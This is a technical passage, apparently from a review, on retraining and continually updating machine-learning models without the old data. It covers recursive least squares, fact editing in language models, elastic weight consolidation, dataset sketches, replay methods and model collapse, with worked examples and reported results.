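*Recursive least squares*, or RLS, reaches the same solution without inverting the Gram matrix again for each new sample. It stores the current weights w and the inverse P = G⁻¹. For a single output and a new sample with features φ and target y, the update is

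error: e = y − w · φ

gain: k = Pφ / (1 + φᵀPφ)

new weights: w + ke

new inverse: P − kφᵀP

The gain determines how far each weight moves. It is large in directions that the old data rarely used, because changes there have little effect on the old predictions.

P has p² entries. At four bytes per number, it takes 4 megabytes with 1,000 features and 67 megabytes with 4,096. P is symmetric, so storing half of it is enough. Its size doesn't depend on whether the old dataset had a thousand samples or a billion.

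Each update takes a few multiples of p² operations, or tens of millions for 4,096 features. Inverting the matrix from scratch takes on the order of p³, or about 70 billion. *CFSSeg* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the order-p³ computation in a method for labelling every pixel of an image, because graphics processors can do the matrix operations in parallel. Sequential updates are harder to parallelize, as *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) points out. Ten images with thousands of noise patterns each would produce far more noisy samples than features, so it would be simpler to add them all to G and C and solve once.

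### A worked example

Suppose the old data consist of 100 samples with features (1, 0) and target 1, and one sample with features (0, 1) and target 0. The Gram matrix is diag(100, 1), and the weights (1, 0) fit every sample exactly. A new sample has features (1, 1) and target 3. The model predicts 1, so the error is 2.

P = diag(0.01, 1), so Pφ = (0.01, 1)

k = (0.01, 1) / 2.01 ≈ (0.005, 0.498)

new weights = (1, 0) + 2k ≈ (1.010, 0.995)

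If Δ is the change in the weights, the total squared error on the old data rises by ΔᵀGΔ. Here the increase is 100 × 0.00995² + 0.995² ≈ 1.0. The smallest change in the weights that fits the new sample exactly adds 1 to each weight, which raises the error on the old data by 100 + 1 = 101.

However, RLS hasn't fitted the new sample. It now predicts 2.005, so an error of about 1 remains. The owner can reduce this error by counting the new sample several times:

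| Method | New weights | Remaining new error | Rise in old squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLS, new sample counted once | (1.010, 0.995) | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| RLS, counted 10 times | (1.018, 1.802) | 0.180 | 3.28 |
| RLS, counted 100 times | (1.020, 1.961) | 0.020 | 3.88 |
| RLS, limit of infinite weight | (1.020, 1.980) | 0 | 3.96 |
| Smallest change in weights | (2, 1) | 0 | 101 |

An exact fit raises the old error by only 3.96 if the update accounts for the Gram matrix. Most of the advantage over the smallest change therefore comes from the direction of the update rather than from leaving some of the new error in place.

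Almost all the damage is to the single old sample with features (0, 1). Its prediction should be 0, but it rises to 0.995 after the basic update and to 1.980 in the limit. Joint training protects old abilities in proportion to how often they appear in the data, so a method that reproduces it exactly also gives rare abilities little protection.

Zhuang and colleagues encountered this problem in road scenes, where 55% of the training examples were cars and only 0.3% were tricycles. They estimate the mean and variance of each class's features, then generate artificial features for the rare classes from a normal distribution. These features affect only a temporary copy of the classifier, so they never enter the running sums. With ten real samples, though, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24%, even if the features are normally distributed.

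### The connection to adaptive filtering

Peng and Vidal trace these methods to *adaptive filtering*, a branch of signal processing in which a linear predictor adjusts to each new measurement. RLS goes back to Gauss. The example's rule of making the smallest change in weights is also a classic algorithm, *least mean squares* (LMS), which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960. With a smaller step size, LMS corrects only part of the error.

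LMS stores only the current weights, so it has no information about which directions the old data used. Peng and Vidal explain that LMS can still find weights that fit every task if such weights exist and the tasks keep recurring or are statistically alike. When someone fine-tunes on ten paintings and never returns to the photographs, the tasks neither recur nor are statistically alike.

Adaptive filters often need to give old samples less weight because the signal they track changes over time. RLS can do this with a *forgetting factor*, which multiplies the weight of all earlier samples at each update. In the worked example, a factor of 0.1 gives the same weights as counting the new sample ten times. Over repeated updates, the weight of old data decays exponentially, so with a factor of 0.9 the original data keep 35% of their weight after ten updates.

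RLS also assumes that one set of weights should fit both the old and new data. When the two conflict, it finds a compromise. Peng and Vidal illustrate this with a model that has one weight and two samples. An input of 2 should give 4, and an input of 1 should give 1, so the best weight is 2 for the first sample and 1 for the second. If both samples count equally, least squares chooses 1.8, which fits neither. A *Kalman filter* avoids this by letting the best weights change from task to task according to a linear rule, but using it requires knowing that rule or estimating it from data.

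Rounding errors can also accumulate in RLS. Features from pretrained networks are often nearly redundant, so G has some eigenvalues close to zero, and its inverse has very large entries. Peng and Vidal recommend methods based on the singular value decomposition, which are less sensitive to these errors.

### Linearising the whole network

A network with trainable weights in every layer is not linear in them, but it is approximately linear for small changes. Around the current weights θ₀,

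f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient now serves as the feature vector, with one feature for each trainable weight. Fitting this approximation with squared loss is a convex problem, and all the formulas for the last layer apply.

The approximation fails when the weights have to move far. For example, suppose a model outputs w₁w₂ and starts at (1, 1). To raise the output from 1 to 1.1, solving the linearised problem adds 0.05 to each weight, and the real output becomes 1.1025. To raise it from 1 to 3, the solution adds 1 to each weight, and the real output becomes 4. Linearising again at the new weights would correct the prediction but change the features. The stored Gram matrix would then be out of date, and recomputing it would require the old data.

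Storage is an even bigger obstacle. A network with ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights has 10 million features in its linearised form, so its Gram matrix would take up about 400 terabytes. Even for the earlier example of a rank-8 LoRA update to a single layer, the matrix would need 17 gigabytes.

Running RLS separately in each layer, with that layer's inputs as features, uses less memory. The ten-layer network would then need ten matrices of 1,000 × 1,000 entries, or 40 megabytes in total. However, each layer's problem is convex only while the other layers stay fixed, and updating one layer changes the inputs to the next, so the result no longer exactly matches joint training. According to Peng and Vidal, layer-wise RLS reduces forgetting in practice, but no theoretical result shows by how much.

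### Tests on classifiers

*Analytic continual learning* freezes a pretrained network and uses RLS to update a last layer on top of it. *GACL* (2024) extended this to sequences in which earlier classes can reappear. Its frozen network was a vision transformer pretrained on 611 ImageNet classes. A layer of random weights expanded the network's output to 5,000 features, and RLS trained a classifier on these in five stages. The table compares GACL's final accuracy with that of the best replay method, which used the same frozen network and stored either 500 or 2,000 old images.

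| Dataset | GACL, no stored images | Replay, 500 images | Replay, 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 70.31% | 55.35% | 64.30% |
| ImageNet-R | 42.22% | 35.60% | 42.05% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 62.68% | 40.12% | 51.12% |

Another test, on CIFAR-100, supports the claim that the order of the data doesn't matter. It varied the share of classes that appeared in only one stage. With shares of 0%, 50% and 100%, GACL's final accuracy was 69.94%, 70.31% and 69.97%, while the accuracy of the replay method with 500 images fell from 60.54% to 55.35% to 53.14%.

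Replay did better during training. Averaged over training on CIFAR-100, its accuracy with 2,000 images was 60.62%, compared with 57.99% for GACL. GACL also doesn't save space on small images. A Gram matrix for 5,000 features takes up 100 megabytes at four bytes per number, while 2,000 uncompressed CIFAR-100 images take up about 6 megabytes.

Most tests of analytic continual learning use classifiers. Besides the work on road scenes and pixel labels, *AL-GNN* (2025) uses the method to classify nodes in graphs. A classifier only has to separate a limited number of categories, and features that do this well may lack the detail needed to generate an image. Classification accuracy also doesn't measure whether a generator would copy its new training images.

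### Editing facts in a language model

Some language-model methods use the same mathematics. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) applies RLS to models that learn a series of question-and-answer tasks with access only to the current task's data. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to change individual facts in a model. Each fact is an extreme case of scarce data, and a model may need thousands of such changes over its lifetime.

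Their method, RLSEdit, treats a linear layer inside the network as a table of keys and values. The keys K are the layer's inputs when the model processes a fact, and the values V are the outputs that the layer should produce. The new weights W minimise

Σ ‖KᵢW − Vᵢ‖² + λ²‖W − W₀‖² + μ²‖K₀W − V₀‖²

The first term fits all the edits so far, the second keeps W near the original weights W₀, and the third preserves the layer's outputs on a set of background inputs K₀. These inputs affect the solution through their Gram matrix K₀ᵀK₀ and their products with the values, K₀ᵀV₀, just as old images do in the last layer of a diffusion model.

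Wang and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. Afterwards, 89.94% of the edits made with RLSEdit succeeded, compared with 74.76% for fine-tuning and 66.78% for AlphaEdit, which allows only changes that leave the background outputs unchanged. On related facts that should have stayed the same, RLSEdit scored 60.56%, fine-tuning 39.69% and AlphaEdit 51.79%. RLSEdit also better preserved the model's general knowledge, mathematics and programming ability. On Qwen 2.5 7B, RLSEdit and AlphaEdit were almost tied, with success rates of 94.45% and 94.10%, and AlphaEdit did slightly better on related facts.

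After all 10,000 edits to Llama 3, only 71.22% of the first 500 still worked. Exact least squares gives early and late edits equal weight, so their order should not matter if the stored keys and values remain correct. Some early edits may have stopped working because later ones changed how the rest of the network responds, making the early values out of date.

The two penalties also needed tuning. Removing the penalty on distance from the original weights reduced the success rate to 87.0% on Llama 3, but Qwen 2.5 did best without it. Removing the background term could make the equations numerically unstable. The researchers therefore recommend a small trial to choose λ and μ for each new model.

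### Convex training of a score network

Training both layers of a two-layer network is not normally a convex problem, but *Analyzing Neural Network-Based Generative Diffusion Models through Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Pilanci, 2024) shows how to rewrite it as one for small score networks. The paper does this for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

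For data in one dimension, such a network computes a function made of straight segments. Ordinary training has to find where the segments meet, which is the non-convex part. Zhang and Pilanci prove that there is a best solution with bends only at the training points. Since those positions are known, the only remaining task is to choose how sharply the function bends at each one:

minimise ½‖Ay + b‖² + β‖y‖₁

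Here y contains the sizes of the bends, A depends on the distances between training points, b comes from the noise the network should predict, and β is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This is a *lasso* problem, a standard convex problem whose last term tends to set many entries of y to zero. If the network has enough hidden units, the solution gives weights that reach the lowest possible training loss.

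In higher dimensions, each ReLU unit is active for some samples and inactive for the others. The convex version lists every possible pattern of activity and fits a separate linear map for each, which turns the problem into least squares. If the data matrix has n samples and rank r, the number of patterns is at most

2r [e(n − 1)/r]^r

For 1,000 samples with rank 100, this bound on the number of patterns is about 10¹⁴⁶. The true number may be far smaller, but listing the patterns soon becomes impractical as the dimension grows. Zhang and Pilanci tested their method on one-dimensional distributions and a two-dimensional spiral, for which they used a simplified version of the problem.

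They did not study retraining, and the Gram matrix doesn't provide an easy way to add it. In one dimension, every new training point adds possible bends, so the features change. A Gram matrix of the old features contains no information about the new ones. The owner would need to fix a list of features in advance, which again means training only the last layer.

### Overfitting with a perfect solver

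If G + λI is invertible, the solution is unique, and neither the starting weights nor the learning rate affects it. Without a ridge penalty, a dataset with fewer samples than features has many perfect fits, and the one gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights. In either case, the model can still overfit at the minimum of the training loss.

*Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (George, Veiga and Macris, 2025) calculates this effect for a diffusion model with p fixed random features and a last layer trained by ridge regression on n samples from a Gaussian. It considers the limit in which n, p and the data dimension all grow in proportion. When training averages over unlimited noise patterns for each sample, the solution generalises if p is well below n and memorises if p is well above n, with the change occurring around p = n.

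The number of noise patterns per sample also matters. With one pattern per sample, the error in the score at low noise was at least 100 times smaller than with unlimited patterns, and the model showed no sign of memorisation. When p exceeds n, more patterns bring the solution closer to the empirical score. In simulations with 50 patterns per sample, George and colleagues started generation near a training sample. The model often returned to that sample when p was larger than n, but never when p was smaller.

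A last layer trained on ten images alone would almost always have more features than images. Old data help by determining the weights in the directions they cover, but the new samples still determine the weights in the other directions almost alone. Counting the new samples more heavily therefore also increases the effect of their errors. In the worked example, if the new sample's target were too high by 1, the second weight would be too high by 0.498 with that sample counted once, and by 0.980 with it counted 100 times.

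An exact solution also loses some of the protection against memorization that gradient descent can provide. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) trained a two-layer score network on ten points in the plane. With a small learning rate, the network generated points close to the training data. The paper argues that large learning rates prevent this by keeping training from settling near the empirical score. An exact solver can't benefit from early stopping either, because it fits the weak directions in the Gram matrix at the same time as the strong ones.

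Ridge regression can restore some of this protection. If it starts from zero weights, it learns a fraction g/(g + λ) of the solution in a direction with eigenvalue g. With λ = 10, this is 91% for g = 100 but only 9% for g = 1. *Denoising Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines a limit on the rank of the output, which is not a convex constraint.

The owner still has to choose λ, but least squares makes cross-validation much cheaper. For a given λ, the error on a sample left out of training is

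left-out error = e / (1 − h), where h = φᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹φ

Here e is the error on that sample after training on all the data, and G includes the sample. In the worked example, e = 0.995 and h = 0.5025, which gives a left-out error of 2, the same as before the update. One fit therefore gives the result of leaving out each sample in turn. For a diffusion model, the owner would have to leave out all the noisy versions of an image together, which takes a slightly larger calculation but no retraining.

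### Missing features

Whatever its weights, the last layer gives the same prediction for two inputs with the same features, even when the convex problem is solved exactly. Suppose the new sample in the worked example had features (1, 0), like the 100 old samples with target 1, but still had a target of 3. Counting it once would give a prediction of 1.02 for all 101 samples. Counting it 100 times would give a prediction of 2, which is off by 1 for each of them.

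Adding random features, as GACL does, can make it easier for a linear layer to use differences that the frozen network has kept, but can't recover those it has discarded. *GACL* gives its need for a well-trained frozen network as its main limitation. A face generator that adapts badly to cats may therefore need changes in its earlier layers, and retraining those is not a convex problem.

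## What has to be kept of the past data?

When only the last layer is trained with squared error, the Gram matrix and one other matrix can replace all the old data. A few simple generative models also have small, exact summaries of their training data. A deep network has no such summary, so retraining it has to rely on an approximation, such as a record of which weights mattered, a list of averages, some stored examples, or new samples from the old model.

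### A summary that loses nothing

To fit a Gaussian, the owner needs only the number of samples n, their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ. New data can then be added without the old samples:

n = n₁ + n₂

μ = (n₁μ₁ + n₂μ₂) / n

Σ = (n₁Σ₁ + n₂Σ₂) / n + (n₁n₂ / n²)(μ₁ − μ₂)(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ

Suppose that 100 old measurements have mean 0 and variance 1, and ten new ones have mean 2.2 and variance 1. From these counts, means and variances alone, the owner can compute a combined mean of 0.2 and variance of 1.4, the same as if they had fitted all 110 measurements together. The summary is only exact for this model, though. One cluster and two separate clusters can have the same mean and variance, so an owner who later switches to a two-mode model can't recover the modes from the summary.

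Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. Once its value is known, the other details of the data give no further information about the model's parameters. According to the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, which *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) describes as a foundational result, only *exponential families* have sufficient statistics that stay the same size as the data grow. In these models, the log-probability of a sample has the form

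log p(x) = η(θ) · h(x) + a(x) − log Z(θ)

where the features h(x) don't depend on the parameters θ. Adding up the log-probabilities of many samples therefore requires only the count and the sum of h(x). *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) adds a condition, which is that the range of possible data must not depend on θ. A uniform distribution from zero to an unknown maximum breaks this condition, and the largest sample is then a sufficient statistic even though the model is not an exponential family.

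An equal mixture of two Gaussians with unknown centres a and b already has no such summary. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a sample is

log [½ e^(−(x − a)²/2) + ½ e^(−(x − b)²/2)]

and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into fixed features of x multiplied by functions of a and b. In a deep network, the features themselves change whenever the weights do. However, the theorem rules out only exact summaries, and an approximate one may be good enough.

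Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of each class from a linear function of the features, shows how good an approximation can be. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds on Khan and Swaroop's result that a small set of artificial inputs, numbering no more than the rank of the feature matrix, can reproduce the gradient of the old loss exactly. However, each input needs a weight that changes during training and can only be computed from the old data. Jung and colleagues instead use fixed weights, choosing them and the inputs to match the curvature of the old loss. During later training, a penalty keeps the model's predictions on these inputs close to what they were.

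On ImageNet, with the classes arriving in stages, the method reached 60% accuracy using a memory equal to 0.3% of the data, compared with 30% for storing the same amount of real examples. With a memory of 2%, it reached 74%, close to the 77.6% from training on all the classes at once.

### Lower bounds on memory

No method can compress every possible past. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, study a learner that sees k classification tasks in turn. It can draw as many samples as it likes from each task, but at the end its error on every task must be at most ε. They prove that for some families of classifiers, any such learner needs a memory of at least the order of

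k · d · b / ε bits

where d measures the complexity of the family and b is the number of bits in one example. The requirement grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so learning them in one model saves nothing over learning them separately.

The proof models memory as messages between three people. Alice sees the early tasks and sends a message to Bob, who sees the last task and sends a message to Charlie, who has to label a test example. Only a small part of Alice's data matters for that example, but she doesn't know which part, so either she must pass on nearly everything or Bob must send a very long message. The owner of a generative model faces a similar difficulty when summarising old data before knowing what the new data will be.

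Making c passes over the task sequence reduces the memory needed to about (k/ε)^(2/c) · d · b, ignoring smaller factors. For k = 100 tasks and an error of ε = 1%, k/ε is 10,000, so (k/ε)^(2/c) is 100 with four passes and 10 with eight. An owner whose old data are gone can't make a second pass, but replaying stored or generated examples is a partial substitute.

These bounds describe the worst case, and their proof uses classifiers constructed for that purpose. Photographs and paintings have much in common, so a generator may need far less memory to learn both.

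### Comparing the storage

Suppose the old dataset contains 70,000 colour photographs of 512 × 512 pixels, and the model is Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table uses one byte for each colour value in a photograph and four bytes for every other number.

| What the owner keeps | Storage |
|---|---|
| All photographs, uncompressed | 55 GB |
| All photographs as Stable Diffusion latents | 4.6 GB |
| 700 photographs (1%) | 0.55 GB |
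| 700 latents | 46 MB |
| Mean and covariance of the pixels | 1.2 TB |
| Gram matrix for the last layer | 33 MB |
| Old weights, for generative replay | 3.4 GB |
| Old weights and one importance value per weight | 6.9 GB |
| Old weights and all pairwise importance values | 3 million TB |
| Sketch of 10,000 random averages | 80 KB |

An exact summary can take up more space than the data. The covariance matrix of the pixels is more than 20 times as large as the photographs, and it would still describe faces badly because a Gaussian over pixels can't represent their structure. Ordinary image compression would also make the photographs much smaller than their size in the table.

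### Remembering which weights mattered

*Elastic weight consolidation*, or EWC, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, stores an estimate of how sensitive the old loss is to each weight. Later training minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) (θ − θ*)ᵀ F (θ − θ*)

where θ* is the old weights. The *Fisher information* F is the average of ggᵀ over the old data, where g is the gradient for one sample. If the model fits the old data well, F approximates the curvature of the old loss, so the penalty estimates how much a change in the weights would increase forgetting.

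The formula also has a Bayesian interpretation. The posterior probability of the weights given both datasets is proportional to their posterior given the old data, multiplied by the likelihood of the new data. EWC approximates the old-data posterior with a Gaussian centred on θ*, whose negative logarithm is, up to a constant, the quadratic penalty.

The full matrix F is far too large to store, so most implementations keep only its diagonal, which has one number per weight. This ignores interactions between weights. Suppose the old loss is 25(w₁ + w₂)² and both weights start at zero. Adding 0.1 to one weight and subtracting 0.1 from the other leaves the loss unchanged, while adding 0.1 to both raises it by 1. The diagonal penalty is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

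Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, found a better approximation for diffusion models. When an image is mostly noise, the best prediction of the noise is almost the image itself, multiplied by a constant. The network then behaves much like a simple linear function, and the gradients for different samples lie along nearly the same line. F is therefore close to a matrix of rank one:

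F ≈ c μμᵀ, which gives the penalty (λ/2) c [μ · (θ − θ*)]²

where μ is the average gradient and c is a single number. Storing μ takes as much space as storing the diagonal. In the example with two weights, μ is proportional to (1, 1), and the rank-one penalty is exactly right.

To check the approximation, they trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits that was small enough to compute the full matrix. The second-largest eigenvalue was less than 40% of the largest at step 100 of the noising process and 2.2% at step 700. The diagonal approximation had a relative error close to 100% at every noise level they tested. One weakness of the method is that the average gradient is zero at an exact minimum of the old loss, so μ depends on whatever gradient remains when training stops.

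They then trained larger models on sequences of image classes, splitting CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and a 32 × 32 version of ImageNet into 20 tasks of 50 classes each. Some methods also used *generative distillation*, in which the previous model generates images of earlier classes and the new model learns to match the previous model's noise predictions on those images. They measured forgetting as the average rise in a task's FID after the model had learned that task.

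| Method | CIFAR-10, final FID | CIFAR-10, forgetting | ImageNet, final FID | ImageNet, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal EWC | 128.6 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 34.2 |
| Rank-one EWC | 120.0 | 77.4 | 74.3 | 41.3 |
| Distillation | 61.2 | 16.6 | 69.0 | 46.2 |
| Distillation and diagonal EWC | 72.6 | 17.9 | 73.8 | 25.8 |
| Distillation and rank-one EWC | 50.5 | 7.4 | 48.5 | 15.2 |
| Training on all classes together | 23.3 | – | 11.7 | – |

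Neither form of EWC worked well alone. A rank-one penalty leaves the weights free to move in all directions but one. Wang and colleagues explain this differently. They say that the best weights for different tasks may lie far apart, and that the penalty helps only once distillation has brought them closer together.

The penalty can also interfere with learning. Subtracting forgetting from the final FID gives the average FID just after each task. On ImageNet, that average was 22.8 with distillation alone and 33.3 with the rank-one penalty added, so the penalty made the model worse at new tasks but better overall by the end. On CIFAR-10, the averages were similar, at 44.6 and 43.1. The ImageNet results also varied considerably between the three runs, with a standard error of 12.9 for forgetting under distillation alone.

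### Keeping averages in a sketch

A *sketch* replaces a dataset with the averages of m fixed random functions. A common choice uses random frequencies ω₁, …, ωₘ:

zⱼ = (1/n) Σ exp(i ωⱼ · xᵢ)

The real and imaginary parts of zⱼ are the averages of cos(ωⱼ · x) and sin(ωⱼ · x). Two sketches can be merged by averaging them, weighted by their sample counts. The owner can regenerate the frequencies from a random seed, so they take up almost no space.

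The frequencies determine how much detail the sketch records. Low frequencies describe the overall shape of the data, and higher ones reveal where individual samples lie. In the earlier example with samples at −1 and +1, the average of cos(ωx) is cos ω, whereas for a standard normal distribution it is e^(−ω²/2). The two averages are similar at ω = 1 (0.54 and 0.61) but far apart at ω = 3 (−0.99 and 0.01).

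Schellekens and Jacques (2020), in *Compressive Learning of Generative Networks*, train a generator to match a stored sketch. The generator produces a batch of samples, the algorithm calculates the same averages for them, and gradient descent reduces the squared difference:

Σⱼ |zⱼ − average_generated[exp(i ωⱼ · x)]|²

With many frequencies, this approximates the squared MMD, a distance between sets of samples, which MMD Guidance uses to steer a frozen model. Training uses the original data only once, to make the sketch.

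They tested the method on three two-dimensional shapes: a spiral, a circle and a group of six Gaussians. Each had 100,000 points, and the sketch contained 10,000 averages. The generated points resembled the originals, with a few outliers and some missing regions, but the paper gives no numerical score. The compression was also modest, from 200,000 numbers in the points to 20,000 in the sketch, counting real and imaginary parts separately.

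Sketches have compressed data much further for simpler models. *Sketching Datasets for Large-Scale Learning (long version)* (Gribonval, Chatalic and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that reduced 1,000 hours of speech, or 50 gigabytes, to a few kilobytes and then fitted a mixture of Gaussians for recognising speakers. On the same laptop, the usual algorithm had enough memory for only five hours of speech and gave worse results. In another test, sketching 10 million versions of handwritten digits reduced the memory needed for clustering by a factor of about 10,000, with almost the same accuracy.

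The required sketch size depends on the model being fitted. For clustering, it is roughly the number of clusters times the dimension of the data. Schellekens and Jacques leave open how large a sketch a deep image generator would need and how to choose its frequencies. So the 80-kilobyte sketch in the storage table might not contain enough information to preserve a face generator.

To use a sketch in retraining, the owner could set the target to a weighted average of the old and new sketches. The old part would be accurate if it came from a large dataset, but the new part would have the sampling error of any average of ten samples. A generator that matched enough frequencies exactly would have to copy those ten samples.

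### Choosing which examples to store

Storing real examples is simpler, but if only a few are kept, the old data is scarce too. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) derives a bound on the gap between training and test error that shrinks as 1/√(stored examples + new examples). Adding 90 stored examples to ten new ones reduces this factor from 0.32 to 0.10. The bound also contains a term for how much information the weights retain about the data, and this term can grow enough to cancel the reduction. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports that a large store of old examples reduces forgetting but weakens the signal from the new task.

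Choosing past examples carefully can help when there is room to keep only a few. Wang, Qi and Sengupta (2024), in *Continual Learning of Personalized Generative Face Models with Experience Replay*, updated personalized face generators as new photographs of each person arrived. They used ten batches of photographs for each of five celebrities. Each batch came from a single occasion, so its photographs had similar lighting and clothing.

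Their method represents each photograph as a point in the generator's input space. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the region they enclose, which contains every weighted average of them. The method samples many selections of photographs and keeps the one whose convex hull lies closest to the other available photographs. A generator that can still reproduce the selected photographs should also be able to produce the ones inside the hull.

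The table compares this method with random selection. The scores are the rise in FID on earlier batches by the end of training, so lower is better.

| Photographs stored | Random selection | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| 3 | 61.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 46.1 | 41.7 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 29.2 |

Selecting photographs by convex hull reduced forgetting by about 20% with three photographs, but was slightly worse than random selection with ten, when there was room for one from every batch. Selecting them by clustering was worse than random selection at every size. For daily updates over five years, Wang and colleagues estimate that storing one photograph per day would take 9.1 gigabytes, and storing 30% as many would take 2.7 gigabytes. The experiment covered only ten updates, too few to tell whether the advantage would last five years.

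### Storing latents instead of images

At four bytes per number, Stable Diffusion's *latents*, the compressed images to which it adds noise, take up one twelfth of the space of the uncompressed 512 × 512 images. The encoder has to stay frozen, because changing it would make the stored latents out of date.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* taught a model five subjects in sequence and repeated the experiment ten times. Image alignment measures how closely generated images match the reference images. After the model had learned the last subject, its images of the first had an alignment score of 77.59%, 14% higher than the baselines. Replaying randomly selected stored latents worked better than replaying those most similar to the current training images, perhaps because similar latents cover less of what the model could forget.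 Reversing the order of the subjects produced a similar pattern.

Latent replay even did better than ordinary replay that had a much larger memory. Compression alone doesn't easily explain this. The model converts stored images into latents before training on them, so both methods should give it nearly the same input. Another difference between the implementations may have contributed.

### Letting the old model supply its own past

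*Generative replay* uses samples from the old model in place of stored data. It needs no storage beyond the old weights, which the owner will often keep anyway. Diff-Tuning used it in a single round of fine-tuning and improved performance on the new data. Over many rounds, however, each model may train on the mistakes of the one before.

The problem appears even in a model that can represent the data perfectly. Suppose the data come from a one-dimensional Gaussian. In each round, the owner draws n samples from the current model, discards everything else and fits a new Gaussian to them. With n = 10, the average standard deviation falls by 2.7% per round and is 6% of its original value after 100 rounds. With n = 1,000, about 97.5% remains after 100 rounds. Rare outputs can also disappear in a single round if the samples include none of them.

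*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) identifies three sources of error that build up over repeated rounds of training on generated data. The samples are finite, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best weights. Generation settings can add to the damage. Language models often sample at a low temperature, which favours likely words, so the generated text lacks some of the rare ones. *Model collapse* is the resulting loss of quality and variety. Unlike forgetting, it can happen without any new data, but both can occur in generative replay.

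Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, tested how quickly this happens. They trained diffusion models and GANs on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, then repeatedly retrained each model on only its own output. FID rose until the generated images were as far from the original flowers as the vehicles and animals in CIFAR-10. Models that generated flowers by category lost the link between images and labels even sooner. Within a few rounds, a classifier trained on their images identified real flowers barely better than chance.

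Losing reliable labels matters for replay because a model can keep producing good pictures but mislabel them. However, this experiment removed all real data after the first round, whereas a replay method would keep adding real data from new tasks.

Zverev and colleagues also examined DDGR, an existing replay method that trains a classifier and a diffusion model together. A simple linear test on the classifier's internal features could distinguish real images from replayed ones at least 99.9% of the time. The replayed images therefore differed from real ones, though an easily detected difference isn't necessarily harmful. Zverev and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but their experiments can't show this, and other researchers have found conditions that prevent it.

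### When repeated retraining stays stable

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, analyse a model that keeps its original real dataset. In each round, it continues training on that dataset plus λ generated samples for every real one. They prove that the weights return toward the best possible ones if they start close enough and

λ (1 + Lε/a) < 1/2

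where ε is the distance between the real data and the best distribution the model can represent, a is the curvature of the loss at that solution, and L measures how strongly the curvature depends on the data. If the model can represent the data exactly, ε is zero and λ must be below 1/2, so at least two thirds of the training data must be real. With λ = 0.25, each round then leaves at most about a third of the previous error in the weights. This result assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, the weights stay near the best ones but don't reach them.

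The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In experiments, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 remained stable with equal amounts of real and generated data. On a dataset of faces, stability required λ below about 0.5. Models trained only on their own output deteriorated on both datasets.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* gives an exact criterion for a Gaussian. The owner never discards any data. In round t, a new batch joins the pool, and a share sₜ of that batch comes from the current model. The owner then refits the Gaussian to the whole pool, without knowing which samples are real. The estimate converges to the true distribution if and only if

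Σₜ (1 − sₜ) × (size of batch t / size of the pool after adding it) = ∞

Each term is the newly added real data's share of the pool. Any constant share of real data in the batches is enough, however small. The share can also fall toward zero, if slowly enough. With equal batches, a real share of 1/log(t + 2) satisfies the criterion, but 1/√t does not.

Convergence can be too slow to be useful. If less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error in the mean falls as 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, just as it would with real data alone. If more than half is generated, the squared error falls as N^(−2(1−s)), where s is the generated fraction of each batch. Halving the squared error then takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99% is.

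If no new real data arrive, the error stays between one and two times that of the first fit, because the original samples remain in the pool. The paper's experiments with a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 mostly match the theory. Without new real images, FID never improved but stayed bounded. When the batches were mostly generated images, FID improved at first and then stopped improving, although the Gaussian theory predicts continued improvement.

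### Applying the conditions to ten paintings

Suppose the owner of a face generator has lost the original photographs and wants to add ten paintings, and later other small datasets. With no real photographs, λ is infinite for the faces, so Bertrand and colleagues' condition can't hold. The Gaussian result doesn't apply either, because its pool includes the original data.

The owner can avoid compounding errors by always generating the faces with the original model instead of the latest one. Those faces will contain the original model's errors, but the errors won't grow from round to round. The ten paintings take up only about 8 megabytes as uncompressed 512 × 512 images, so if the owner is allowed to keep them, the owner has little reason to replace them with generated copies.

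Generated paintings can't make up for the shortage of real ones. In the Gaussian model, the squared error in the estimated mean after ten real samples is one tenth of the variance. Adding generated samples without any new real ones never reduces this error and can double it.

Real samples help much less if the owner loses track of which ones are real. Suppose the owner starts with ten real samples, then adds 100 rounds of samples, each with an average of ten real and 90 generated. The pool then has about 1,010 real samples out of 10,010. According to the paper's formula for the error, the mean of the whole pool is only about as accurate as the mean of 24 real samples. Someone who generates the replay data can avoid this problem by labeling it, but someone who collects images from the web often can't tell which are real.

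### Deleting the data does not guarantee privacy

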